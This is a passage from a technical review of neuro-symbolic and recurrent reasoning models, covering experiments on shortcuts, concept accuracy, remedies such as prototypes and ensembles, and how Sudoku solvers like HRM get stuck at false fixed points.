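Mixing two kinds of problem did not remove BERT's cues. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied a much simpler task in which they could control a cue exactly. The network sees three arbitrary tokens that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of a new triple with the same pattern, and must supply the last. If the tokens were words, the answer after "cat dog cat, sun tree" would be "sun", and the answer after "cat dog dog, sun tree" would be "tree".

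Normally, the network has to detect whether the third word repeats the first or the second. Li and Webb created a shortcut by restricting some words to one role, so that they appeared only as A or only as B. When all words were restricted, the network could ignore the repetition and learn, for instance, to repeat the fourth word whenever the third was an A word. At test time, Li and Webb swapped the roles of the two groups. The pattern stayed the same, but this shortcut now gave the wrong answer.

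All the networks did almost perfectly on new triples when the words kept their roles. On the reversed test, transformers trained with every word in a fixed role failed with a vocabulary of 100 words but passed with a larger one. Networks without attention behaved the same way, and with 10,000 words they made no errors at any level of restriction. Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the data, more than the architecture, determines whether a network learns the pattern.

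The larger vocabulary did not remove the shortcut, which still worked on every training example. It probably made the shortcut harder to learn, since the network would have had to memorise the role of each of 10,000 words, while comparing two positions takes the same effort whatever the vocabulary. This may also explain why more varied sampling did not help BERT, because the number of rules in a SimpleLogic problem is easy to estimate however many adjectives the vocabulary contains.

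Li and Webb also replaced the transformers' internal signal for an ABA example with the signal for an ABB example and counted how often the answer changed to match. With unrestricted words and two patterns, it did so in 5% of cases for a vocabulary of 100 and in nearly all cases from 500 words upward. For the vocabulary of 100, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate to 95%. They took these measurements when each network first reached 95% accuracy, and the networks with small vocabularies developed the signal later if training continued.

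The internal measure and the reversed test may not always agree. As Li and Webb gave more words a fixed role, the share of answers changed by the intervention fell from 98% to almost zero. The 98% figure suggests that these networks had vocabularies of more than 100 words, and such networks passed the reversed test. If so, a network can follow the pattern correctly even when the intervention rarely changes its answers. The reversed test is therefore stronger evidence about behaviour, though the task has only two simple patterns and is much simpler than Sudoku.

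### New digits, new arithmetic and longer strategies

All the tests so far either kept the rules the same or gave the system an example of the rule to follow. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested their Iterative Logic Tensor Network (iLTN) on puzzles with new rules as well as new digits. It builds on Logic Tensor Networks, in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so a program can measure how well a set of beliefs satisfies a logical rule and use gradients to improve the fit.

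The iLTN starts from an image of a puzzle and estimates the probability of each digit in each cell. It then repeatedly measures how far these probabilities violate the rules, adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the violation, and concentrates them on the likeliest digits. A small network determines when the process stops. Designers write the rules, called axioms, into the system, starting with the requirement that certain cells must all differ. Training therefore teaches the system to read digits and apply the axioms, but not to discover them.

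Shahid and Rothe compared the iLTN with a Logic Tensor Network that produces its answer in one step:

| What is new in the test | Rules supplied at test time | iLTN | One-step network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9, after training on 0–4 | the same all-different axiom | 31 of 50 puzzles | 4 of 50 puzzles |
| Arithmetic constraints, as in KenKen | new arithmetic axioms | 52% | 22% |
| Hard puzzles that need longer strategies | unclear | 36% | 4% |

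Both networks almost never named the new digits correctly, so the 31 solved puzzles cannot be 31 correctly labelled grids in the usual sense. Shahid and Rothe explain that the iLTN's internal vectors for different unseen digits were far enough apart for the network to distinguish images of different digits. This was sufficient to apply the all-different rule, which is good evidence that the rule had not become tied to the digits 0 to 4.

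KenKen is a puzzle in which groups of cells must produce a target number, such as two cells that add up to 7. The iLTN had trained only on the all-different rule, and the researchers added the arithmetic axioms to its loop for the test. Its score of 52% shows that it could often use a rule it was given, but the test did not require it to infer what addition means from examples. The one-step network has no loop in which to apply the axioms at each round, so part of its disadvantage may come from having fewer chances to use them.

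In the last test, the systems had trained on puzzles that need only simple strategies. Shahid and Rothe define a larger set of axioms describing complex strategies for the hard puzzles, but the paper does not make clear whether the iLTN receives them at test time. These axioms would not change which grids are valid, since the strategies follow from the basic rule, but they would save the system much of the work of combining simple deductions. If the iLTN scored 36% without them, the result is evidence of a procedure that extends to longer chains of deductions. If it had them, the score mostly measures how well it follows written instructions.

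Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning needs its own training objective, beyond learning to recognise symbols. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the iLTN has both a loop and a loss that scores every round, while the one-step network has neither. A one-step network might fail on long deductions whatever its training objective. The test sets are also small, and the iLTN's stated overall accuracy of 51.2% doesn't quite match the 50.0% average of its three scores.

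### Combining rules learned from different puzzles

A person had to write the iLTN's new axioms, whereas He and Wu tested whether a system could learn two sets of rules from separate examples and then combine them. They chose X-Sudoku, which also requires each of the two main diagonals to contain every digit once. Ordinary Sudoku has 810 pairs of cells that must differ, and X-Sudoku adds 54. The diagonals contain 72 pairs, but 18 of them already share a box.

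He and Wu's system learned the ordinary Sudoku rules from 1,000 solved grids, as it had for Sudoku-Extreme. It learned the diagonal rules the same way, from 1,000 random grids that obeyed only the diagonal requirement. He and Wu then merged the two lists of rules and gave the system 200 X-Sudoku puzzles, each with exactly one solution. It solved none of them with the ordinary rules alone and all 200 with the merged list, although no training grid had been chosen to satisfy both sets of rules.

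The zero is expected from a system that uses its rules faithfully. An X-Sudoku puzzle can have many completions that are valid as ordinary Sudoku, and a solver without the diagonal rules has no way to identify the correct one. The contrast shows that the diagonal rules were necessary for these puzzles and that the system could use them in a setting where it had never encountered them.

Merging works because the system stores each rule as a separate entry, and an entry has no effect unless the current grid violates it. Conventional constraint solvers combine rules in the same way. The cost tables that Defresne and colleagues trained could probably be combined too, by adding the penalties before calling the solver. HRM and TRM have no comparable operation because nobody knows which of their weights encode the diagonals or the rows.

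Lists learned from examples can also contain coincidences, which makes them risky to apply to a new puzzle. By chance, three pairs of cell-and-digit statements that the rules allow never occurred together in the 1,000 ordinary grids. Treating these pairs as forbidden would have ruled out the correct solution to 4.0% of a sample of ordinary puzzles. With only 100 grids, there were 72,306 such coincidences. He and Wu's system avoids them by recording forbidden pairs only within groups that have a constant number of true statements. This works for rules of the form "each digit occurs exactly once", which both parts of X-Sudoku have. A KenKen rule such as "these two cells add up to 7" does not have that form, so the method would need another way to separate rules from coincidences.

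## Experiments on whether neuro-symbolic systems learn the intended concepts

The theory of reasoning shortcuts shows which assignments of symbols fit every training label in a neuro-symbolic system with built-in rules, but not which of them the network will learn. To find out, researchers train networks on tasks where they know the true symbols and compare the learned symbols with the true ones.

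### Label accuracy and concept accuracy

Label accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct, such as the sums in digit addition. Concept accuracy is the share of intermediate symbols that are correct, such as the individual digits. Measuring concept accuracy requires the true digit for every test image, even if training uses only the sums.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained DeepProbLog on MNIST-EvenOdd with an extra loss term that should encourage the network to use more of its symbols. The training data contain only eight sums, each in both orders: 0+6, 2+8, 4+6, 4+8, 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9. DeepProbLog got 99% of the sums right but only 1% of the digits.

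The network used only three of the ten symbols. Just two of the maps that fit all eight sums use so few:

| Image shows | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Second map | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Under the first map, 2+8 becomes 5+5 and 4+6 becomes 7+3, so both still equal 10. Both maps get every digit wrong. Although 36 maps fit the data, the scores barely varied over ten training runs, so practically every run must have ended at one of these two. Networks may end at these maps because they require fewer distinctions between images.

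The 99% must come from test pairs of the same kinds as the training pairs. For instance, both maps give 6 on 0+1. An ordinary in-distribution test would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The paper lists one of the sums as 7+9 with a total of 10, presumably a misprint for 1+9. The paper also gives the number of shortcuts as 49. With 1+9, the sums allow 35 shortcuts, as Takemura and colleagues counted.

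Marconato and colleagues point out that wrong concepts undermine formal verification even if the final answers are right. An engineer might prove that a car stops whenever its pedestrian symbol is on, but the proof doesn't protect pedestrians if that symbol responds to something else.

### Results on the rsbench tasks

MNIST-EvenOdd is part of rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024. The suite also includes procedures for checking in advance whether a task allows reasoning shortcuts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia used two more of its tasks:

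- *Kand-Logic*, named after the painter Kandinsky, shows three images with three coloured shapes each. The label is 1 if all three images follow the same pattern, such as "all shapes differ" or "exactly two colours match". The concepts are the shape and colour of each object.
- *BDD-OIA* consists of about 22,500 dashcam frames. The labels are the actions open to the car (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right), and the concepts are 21 possible reasons, such as a red light or a person in the way.

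They compared DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) and Semantic Loss. Semantic Loss only adds a penalty during training, which grows with the probability that the network's outputs break the rules. These are the three systems' scores without any remedy:

| Task | System | Labels correct | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 87% | 8% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic Loss | 99% | 8% |
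| MNIST-EvenOdd | LTN | 61% | 13% |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 50% | 39% |
| Kand-Logic | Semantic Loss | 50% | 35% |
| Kand-Logic | LTN | 50% | 36% |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 77% | 62% |

Some of these failures are failures to learn the task rather than reasoning shortcuts. On Kand-Logic, all three systems predicted the labels no better than chance, and the concepts little better than guessing among three shapes or three colours. LTN also got many of the sums in MNIST-EvenOdd wrong. A remedy that raises concept accuracy in such cases may do so only by making training easier.

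The 62% on BDD-OIA is lower than the score of about 88% that a system would get by marking every concept absent, since each of the 21 concepts applies to about 12% of the frames on average. Andolfi and Giunchiglia therefore emphasise the macro F1 score. For each concept, F1 combines the share of the network's detections that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. The macro average weights rare and common concepts equally. DeepProbLog's macro F1 on the driving concepts was only 0.08 out of 1.

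### Where errors go unnoticed in digit arithmetic

In 2026, Xu trained models on rsbench's digit arithmetic tasks, with ten runs per task, and looked for test cases where a model gave the right answer but misread a digit. Xu found 94 such cases among 40,000 test answers, all in multiplication problems whose answer is 0.

If a model is given 0 × 3 and reads the 3 as an 8, the product is still 0 and the error goes unnoticed. In a sum, or in a product of two nonzero digits, misreading one digit changes the answer unless a second misreading cancels it.

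Xu predicted this location from the symmetries of the rules. For most answers, relabelling the digits separately for each image can turn any correct pair into any other. For the product 0 it can't, because no relabelling that preserves the set of correct pairs turns (0, 0) into (0, 3). Addition and multiplication have 49 answers that more than one pair of digits can produce, and only the product 0 lacks this symmetry. If both images must use the same relabelling, another 12 answers lack it, such as the sum 10, because 5+5 can't become 4+6. None of the 94 cases occurred at these 12 answers.

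Several controls support the explanation. When Xu gave each image position its own network, 101 cases occurred, again only at the product 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, every case moved with it. Xu also simulated models that misread each digit independently, at the same rates as the trained models. Their unnoticed errors occurred in the same place, but there were 6.2 per run, compared with 9.4 for the trained models. The arithmetic alone therefore explains where the errors occur, and Xu attributes the trained models' additional errors to training.

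Unlike the wrong maps in MNIST-EvenOdd, these cases look like occasional misreading by a network that usually reads digits correctly. The totals are consistent with an even spread of test pairs. If the spread was even, about 3,800 of the answers were products of 0, and the models misread a digit in 2.5% of those. If the training data also covered all pairs, no consistent shortcut would have let a shared classifier fit every label. The experiment is good evidence about where labels fail to expose mistakes, but weaker evidence about which shortcuts networks adopt when several fit.

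In a second experiment, Xu used the rule from CLE4EVR, an rsbench task about matching objects, with synthetic inputs instead of rendered scenes. Twenty models made 20,223 errors that left the label correct, and the symmetries of the rule accounted for all of them. This result was guaranteed, however, because the symmetries of this rule connect every correct solution to every other.

### Satisfying a rule without using it

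A system can also satisfy "P implies Q" by never asserting P. Zenan Li and colleagues described this failure in 2022, in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. This failure differs from confusing two concepts because the network may not learn Q at all.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested for reasoning shortcuts with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from every 6 and gave the systems the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognise 6s, or by the shortcut of never classifying a rotated image as a 9.

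Let p be the probability that the network assigns to "the rotated image is a 9", and q the probability it assigns to "the upright image is a 6". If the system treats the two as independent, a natural loss is

$$-\ln\big(1-p(1-q)\big).$$

Lowering p and raising q both reduce this loss, but lowering p is usually much easier at the start. The network has seen labelled 9s but no labelled 6s, so p might be 0.6 and q only 0.01. Networks normally convert scores to probabilities with a function that flattens out near 0 and 1. At these values, a small change in the score behind p affects the loss about 40 times as much as the same change in the score behind q. As p falls, raising q also reduces the loss by less.

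| System | All digits read correctly | Rotated 6s not read as 9 | Upright 6s read as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without the rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 87.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Semantic Loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| LTN | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

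DeepProbLog, NeurASP and Semantic Loss almost always satisfied the rule but never recognised a 6. The ordinary network, which had no rule, classified about two thirds of the rotated 6s as 9s, so the other three had learned to avoid an answer they would otherwise have given. Overall accuracy hides much of the problem because only about a tenth of the digits are 6s. Li and colleagues' proposed remedy also recognised no 6s in this comparison.

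Takemura and Inoue count a high value in the middle column as satisfying the rule. But a good digit reader should have a low value there, since a rotated 6 normally looks like a 9. DeepStochLog, which builds its logic from probabilistic grammars, comes closest to the intended solution. Takemura and Inoue's method learned to recognise 6s but also seems to have suppressed many 9s.

### Differentiable logic programming

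Their method encodes every rule as a row of a matrix. The network outputs a truth value between 0 and 1 for each basic statement, and a matrix multiplication calculates how far the statements in a rule hold together. For n statements with values w₁ to wₙ, the result is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i-(n-1)\Big).$$

The rule about 6s is violated when the rotated image is a 9 and the upright one is not a 6. Substituting p for the first condition and 1 − q for the second gives max(0, p − q). The loss penalises this value and directly corrects the outputs responsible. Raising q now reduces the violation as much as lowering p by the same amount.

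Takemura and Inoue argue that their encoding forces statements to be nearly true or false, so that the network can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. The formula does not require this, because the violation is also zero when p and q are both 0.3, or when p is 0. Their results do not fully support the explanation either. NeurASP also gives each statement its own output and still fails, while DeepStochLog succeeds with a different design. They acknowledge that the optimisation method must matter too.

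The improvement also depends on the data. On USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, their method recognised 42.4% of 6s and DeepStochLog 56.6%. When the missing MNIST digit was 9 instead of 6, the figures were 65.6% and 96.2%.

The same paper tests MNIST-Half, the task with four sums of the digits 0 to 4 and two reasoning shortcuts. The matrix method and NeurASP both classified about 41% of digits correctly on average over ten runs. In MNIST, 0s and 1s make up about 41% of the digits from 0 to 4, so nearly every run must have classified the 0s and 1s correctly and the 2s, 3s and 4s incorrectly, as both shortcuts do.

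Takemura and Inoue then added new sums to the training data:

| System | Original four sums | With 0+2 | With 0+2, 0+3 and 0+4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, all digit pairs listed | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, compact rules | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Adding 0+2 to the training set already rules out both shortcuts, so any system that still misreads the digits must also be getting training labels wrong. A failure to train therefore seems more likely than Takemura and Inoue's explanation, which is that systems such as DeepProbLog struggle to escape their initial shortcuts. DeepProbLog's accuracy of 0.2% is also far below chance, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

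In the paper's worked example, the rule for the sum 5 counts any reading other than 2 and 3 as a violation. That rule would give the network the digits directly, so the 41% scores suggest that the experiment used a more permissive rule or that training failed.

The method needs no concept labels, but someone must list every rule for particular combinations of symbols, and the matrix grows with that list. On ordinary digit addition, it classified 88.5% of digits correctly, compared with 91.7% when the researchers replaced its formula with multiplication of the truth values.

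### A few concept labels or several tasks

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In MNIST-EvenOdd, labeling 4 and 9 removes every shortcut. Once the model reads 4 correctly, the sums 4+6 and 4+8 determine 6 and 8, which in turn determine 0 and 2. Labeling 9 determines the other odd digits in the same way.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested this by labelling every 4 and 9 in the training set, about 3,360 images, along with other remedies:

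| Remedy | Labelled images | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| Reconstruction | 0 | 17% | 1% | 14% |
| Entropy term | 0 | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Labels for all 4s and 9s | about 3,360 | 1% | 30% | 26% |
| Labels and entropy term | about 3,360 | 97% | 38% | 98% |
| Labels, entropy term and reconstruction | about 3,360 | 98% | 40% | 95% |
| Pretraining on one image per digit | 10 | 64% | 52% | 51% |
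| Prototypes | 10 | 97% | 98% | 95% |

*Percentages are digits read correctly on MNIST-EvenOdd.*

The labels alone helped far less than the theory suggests. DeepProbLog read only 1% of the digits correctly. The labelled digits, 4 and 9, made up a quarter of the total, so it had not learned those either. It got 75% of the sums right. The theory covers only networks that fit all their training labels, which DeepProbLog failed to do.

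Semantic Loss failed for a different reason. It uses the rules only as a training penalty, so the sum it predicts can differ from the total of the digits it predicts, and its label accuracy can be high even when its concepts break the rules. It got 99% of the sums right but only 30% of the digits, which is little more than the share of 4s and 9s. If it had calculated the sums from its predicted digits, reading 4 and 9 correctly would have forced the other digits to be right too.

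Training on several tasks with the same images can replace concept labels, provided that confusions which leave one task's answers correct cause errors on another. In MNIST-EvenOdd, adding a second task, predicting the product of the digits, would remove every shortcut. The sum and product together determine two digits up to their order. The digit 6 is paired with both 0 and 4, so if the network swapped it with one of them, it would get the pair containing the other wrong. The same reasoning fixes the other digits. This approach requires a second set of labels and correct rules for the second task.

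The experiment with extra sums in MNIST-Half tested a simpler version of this idea by adding more examples of the same task. One additional sum was enough for NeurASP with one form of the rules but not with the other, although both forms mean the same thing. Even when more informative data removes a shortcut in theory, training may not find the right solution.

### Reconstruction losses and entropy

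A reconstruction loss requires the system to rebuild the input image from its internal representation. If a network gives images of 0 and 6 the same symbol, the symbol alone doesn't contain enough information to redraw them. The method needs no labels, but it does need a second network to redraw the images, and training that network takes extra computation.

The loss had almost no effect on MNIST-EvenOdd. All three systems still used only about three of the ten symbols, so the loss failed to stop them from merging digits, which is what it is meant to do. One possible reason is that the drawing network got the digit's shape from another part of the representation. Even if the loss had kept all the digits separate, it would not have ruled out the one shortcut that gives every digit its own symbol.

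The entropy term, which also needs no labels, rewards the network for spreading its predictions over more symbols. It helped LTN considerably, but with DeepProbLog it raised label accuracy on the sums from 87% to 99% while concept accuracy fell from 8% to 1%.

Combining the entropy term with the labels for 4 and 9 worked very well for DeepProbLog and LTN, though neither was enough alone. The labels remove the shortcuts in theory, and the entropy term probably helps training avoid poor solutions.

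### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own remedy compares each image with labelled examples. A network turns every image into a vector z. The prototype m_c for digit c is the average vector of its labelled images, and the network calculates

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-\|z-m_c\|^2)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(-\|z-m_{c'}\|^2)}.$$

For example, if an image has squared distances of 1, 3 and 4 from three prototypes, the corresponding probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Training on the sums then adjusts the vectors so that the most probable digits fit the rules. An image of a 2 probably starts close to the labelled 2, so reading 2+8 correctly requires a smaller change to the vectors than reading it as 5+5.

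Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that each update depends both on how far the outputs violate the rules and on how close the image is to each prototype. Contrary to their claim that this doesn't happen in standard networks, the last layer of an ordinary softmax classifier has an update of the same form, with learned weight vectors in place of prototypes. The more important difference is that a prototype always comes from correctly labelled images, so training can't move it freely to a different digit.

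With one labelled image per digit, prototypes brought concept accuracy to 95–98% in all three systems. Ordinary networks that first trained on the same ten images and altered copies of them reached only 51–64%. Repeating this training before every pass through the sums gave 95% with Semantic Loss and 84% with DeepProbLog, but only 27% with LTN. Prototypes are therefore the most reliable way to use the ten labels, although part of their advantage may come from using a different image network.

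On Kand-Logic, systems using prototypes identified 91–94% of the concepts correctly, and systems using ordinary pretraining identified 90–92%. Both used a separate detector to find the individual shapes. Leaving one class without a labelled example reduced the macro F1 of the prototype systems from 0.90–0.94 to 0.64–0.73. The prototype method assumes that images of the same concept lie close together, which is reasonable for digits and simple shapes but much less certain for photographs.

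### Ensembles that express uncertainty

BEARS, a method that Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024, aims to identify ambiguous concepts without trying to choose the right reading. It combines several networks that fit the labels in different ways. In MNIST-Half, one network might classify 2 as 2, another as 3 and another as 4, while all three classify 0 and 1 correctly. Averaging their outputs gives each reading of 2 a probability of one third, so a user can see that the labels do not determine how to classify this digit.

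An ensemble needs no concept labels, but the designers must train and run several networks. Training them the same way from different random starting points may not be enough. In MNIST-EvenOdd, practically all ten DeepProbLog runs with the entropy term ended at one of the two maps that read every digit wrongly. An ensemble of these runs might split its probability between reading a 0 as a 2 and as a 3, but would give almost none to the correct reading. Training therefore has to make the networks differ, and even then the intended reading may still be missing.

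### Known concepts and real scenes

MNIST-EvenOdd and MNIST-Half use training sums chosen to allow shortcuts. This makes the tasks useful for comparing remedies, but the gap between label accuracy and concept accuracy on them doesn't indicate how common shortcuts are in ordinary applications. Digits also have a clear correct reading, so researchers can measure concept accuracy without deciding what the concepts mean.

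That decision is harder in BDD-OIA. Its annotators marked a pedestrian only if the pedestrian caused the car to stop. In one frame, people are crossing the road, but the car stopped for a red light, so the pedestrian label is absent. A network that correctly detects the people would lose concept accuracy. In another frame, the annotators marked a cyclist as being in the way although the cyclist has already moved on. Some frames have both "move forward" and "stop" as correct actions.

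Prototypes helped much less on the driving task than on digits. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 frames with all 21 concepts, which raised macro F1 from 0.08 to 0.16, but the spread in the results was about as large as the score itself. Label accuracy fell from 77% to 63%. The system's inputs also came from an object detector already trained on other labelled images, so the driving labels were not its only supervision.

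Outside a benchmark, nobody has concept labels for every image, but labelling a random sample can still expose the worst failures. A hundred labelled digits would be more than enough to tell 8% concept accuracy from 95%. Rare concepts need larger samples. A person appears as an obstacle in only 0.72% of the BDD-OIA training frames, so collecting 100 examples at random would require annotating about 14,000 frames.

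## Inspection of what trained networks compute

Tests on new puzzles, sizes and symbols measure a network's answers, so researchers must infer its method from them. They can also inspect the network's parameters and the internal states it goes through while solving. How much they find depends on the design. If a system stores its constraints in tables, a person can read them. A recurrent network such as HRM has no tables, and any constraints it has are somewhere in vectors that change at every step.

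### Reading rules out of learned costs

The easiest system to inspect is the Sudoku system of Defresne and colleagues, with its table of costs for every pair of cells. Let C_ij(a, b) be the cost of having digit a in cell i and digit b in cell j. The exact probability of a whole grid would require a sum over all possible grids, which takes far too long to compute. The standard substitute, the pseudo-likelihood, predicts one cell at a time from the other 80 cells of a solved grid. The probability of digit a in cell i is

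$$P(a)=\frac{\exp\big(-\sum_{j\ne i} C_{ij}(a,y_j)\big)}{\sum_{b=1}^{9}\exp\big(-\sum_{j\ne i} C_{ij}(b,y_j)\big)},$$

where y_j is the digit in cell j. The loss adds up −ln P for the correct digit of every cell.

The gradient of this loss explains why training with it stops at a subset of the constraints. Suppose cell i holds a 5 and another cell in its row holds a 3. Training should raise the penalty for having a 3 in both cells. When the model predicts cell i, the upward push on that penalty equals P(3), the probability the model still gives to the wrong digit 3. If all penalties start near zero, P(3) is about 0.11. Once the row penalties have reached 10 for each of the eight wrong digits, P(3) is about 0.00005. The column and the box also contain a 3, but the push on their penalties is the same P(3), so they barely grow. Training also limits the total size of the penalties, which keeps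 unneeded ones at zero. Learning therefore stops once the model has learned one family of constraints, such as the rows.

Ignoring k randomly chosen cells in each prediction fixes this. With k = 10, at least one of the eight other cells in the row is missing about two thirds of the time. If the missing cell is the one that holds the 3, the row costs leave 3 and 5 equally likely, so P(3) is about 0.5 and the column and box costs grow again. Even after the network has learned rows and columns, the row's 3 and the column's 3 are both missing in about 1.4% of predictions if they are in different cells, so training still pushes the box costs up somewhat.

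Defresne and colleagues trained the system ten times for each of several values of k:

| Cells ignored per prediction | Runs that solved all 1,000 test puzzles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 20 | 9 of 10 |
| 50 | 9 of 10 |
| 70 | 10 of 10 |
| 80 | 0 of 10 |

With k = 80 there is nothing left to predict from. Between the extremes, the exact value hardly matters.

The 2025 version by Defresne and colleagues needed only 100 solved grids and a few minutes of training. On Sudoku-Extreme, it solved every test puzzle after training on ten grids and 99 altered copies of each. HRM solved 55.0% with a hundred times as many puzzles.

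To turn the costs into rules, Defresne and colleagues went through the non-zero costs from largest to smallest. They made each one an absolute prohibition if the training grids never contained that pair of digits in those two cells, and stopped at the first cost that the grids contradicted. This recovered all 810 constraints and no others. The procedure needs the learned costs because 100 grids also lack tens of thousands of allowed pairs, as He and Wu found. The network has about 22,000 parameters for 262,440 table entries, too few to store that many coincidences one by one.

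Part of this success comes from the design, which assumes that all rules concern pairs of cells. Defresne and colleagues point out that transformers also compare pairs of positions, and they put more weight on the explanation that a list of rules is much simpler to learn than a function from puzzles to solutions. They estimate that there are about 10²⁷ possible rule sets and 10¹⁵⁸ functions. Both figures are far too low. The 262,440 entries can be marked as allowed or forbidden in about 10^79,000 ways, and the number of functions from puzzles to grids has about 8 × 10⁸² digits. The corrected comparison favours rules even more strongly.

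Defresne and colleagues suspect that purely neural systems have more trouble using the rules to solve puzzles than learning them. HRM has no separate solver, so it is a good system for testing this.

### HRM on almost complete grids

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu gave HRM puzzles far easier than any it had trained on. They made these puzzles by blanking out one row or a single cell of a completed grid. HRM often filled the blanks correctly in its first few outer steps and then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. Its answer stayed stable on only about 75% of the puzzles. On some puzzles with one blank, it never produced the correct grid. HRM rewrites all 81 cells at each step, so it can also overwrite givens.

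On the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, by contrast, HRM never changed a solution once it had found one. Ren and Liu attribute the difference to HRM's training. Its gradient approximation assumes that the state stops changing at the solution, but nothing in the design guarantees this, so HRM has to learn it. Because every training puzzle is very hard, HRM encounters nearly complete grids only when one of its own steps produces one, which rarely happens until late in training.

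Ren and Liu tested this explanation by adding a copy of each training puzzle to the training data, with a random share of the blanks filled in. The retrained HRM no longer failed on very easy puzzles or drifted away from correct answers, and its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. It also now went through nearly identical sequences of states on puzzles with the same blank cells but different digits. Ren and Liu interpret this as a sign of more general rules.

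The original HRM had not learned "each row contains every digit once" in a form that it could apply to any grid, or it would have filled a single blank without practice. But the simplified copies had the same solutions as the originals, so they added no new constraint and only gave HRM practice in starting from an almost finished grid. HRM therefore seems to have failed less because it lacked the rule than because its procedure works only from the kinds of states that occurred in training.

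### Sudden solutions

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's loss falls smoothly from one outer step to the next. But Ren and Liu found that on single puzzles, the loss dropped quickly at first, stayed level for many steps, and then either fell abruptly to zero or never reached it.

Averaging over puzzles hides such jumps. If 16 puzzles each go from 30 wrong cells to none in a single step, one puzzle per step, the average number of wrong cells falls by about two per step, even though no puzzle improves gradually.

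To see what happens during the level stretch, Ren and Liu plotted HRM's state along the two directions in which it varies most. They distinguish four kinds of run:

- HRM finds the solution in the first few steps.
- The state stays near one point for many steps, then leaps away and reaches the solution.
- The state wanders or oscillates and never finds the solution.
- The state settles at a point that encodes a wrong grid.

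The last kind of run ends at a false fixed point, where further steps change nothing. For one puzzle, Ren and Liu started HRM from many points in the plotted plane. HRM reached the solution in one or two steps when it started closer to the true fixed point, but when it started closer to the false one, it stayed there for a long and variable time, sometimes permanently.

### Counting conflicts

Ren and Liu suggest that false fixed points are grids with few rule violations, which small changes only make worse. They measure violations with

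$$E=\sum_{u}\sum_{d}\max\big(0,\ n_u(d)-1\big),$$

where u runs over the rows, columns and boxes, and n_u(d) is the number of times digit d occurs in u.

A 4×4 grid is large enough to show the effect. Take the solution with rows 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321, and suppose that only the first two cells were blank in the puzzle:

| Digits in the first two cells | Repeats in rows | Repeats in columns | Repeats in boxes | E |
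|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With 2 and 1 in the wrong order, the first column contains two 2s and the second contains two 1s. Correcting either cell alone raises E from 2 to 3. A procedure that changes one cell at a time and accepts only improvements would therefore keep the wrong grid, even though the solution is two changes away.

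E behaved similarly in the puzzle that Ren and Liu mapped. Along the straight line from the false fixed point to the true one, it rose slightly and then fell to zero. They caution that it is premature to say HRM minimises E. HRM can change every cell in one step, so the 4×4 example is only an analogy. E also ignores the givens, so any valid grid scores zero, even if it belongs to a different puzzle.

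If the hypothesis is right, though, it is evidence for rule learning. A network could hardly get stuck at grids with few conflicts unless its updates responded to conflicts. Getting stuck is a normal failure for a system with the right constraints but a weak search, such as the standard local search methods that He and Wu tested.

### How Augmented HRM reached 96.9%

If HRM fails because it gets stuck, more attempts from different starting conditions should help. Adding noise directly to the state brought no consistent improvement, so Ren and Liu varied the puzzle and the weights instead. They relabelled the digits of each puzzle in nine ways and translated the answers back. They also used ten checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during the second half of a single training run. They counted any attempt that didn't halt within the step limit as a failure and took a majority vote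 among the rest.

| Method | Without simplified training puzzles | With simplified training puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Checkpoints and relabelling | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Simplified training puzzles add only 4.9 points to a single run. Combined with the other two methods, they cut the failure rate from 14.6% to 3.1%. Perhaps a network that keeps its answer after finding it casts fewer wrong votes.

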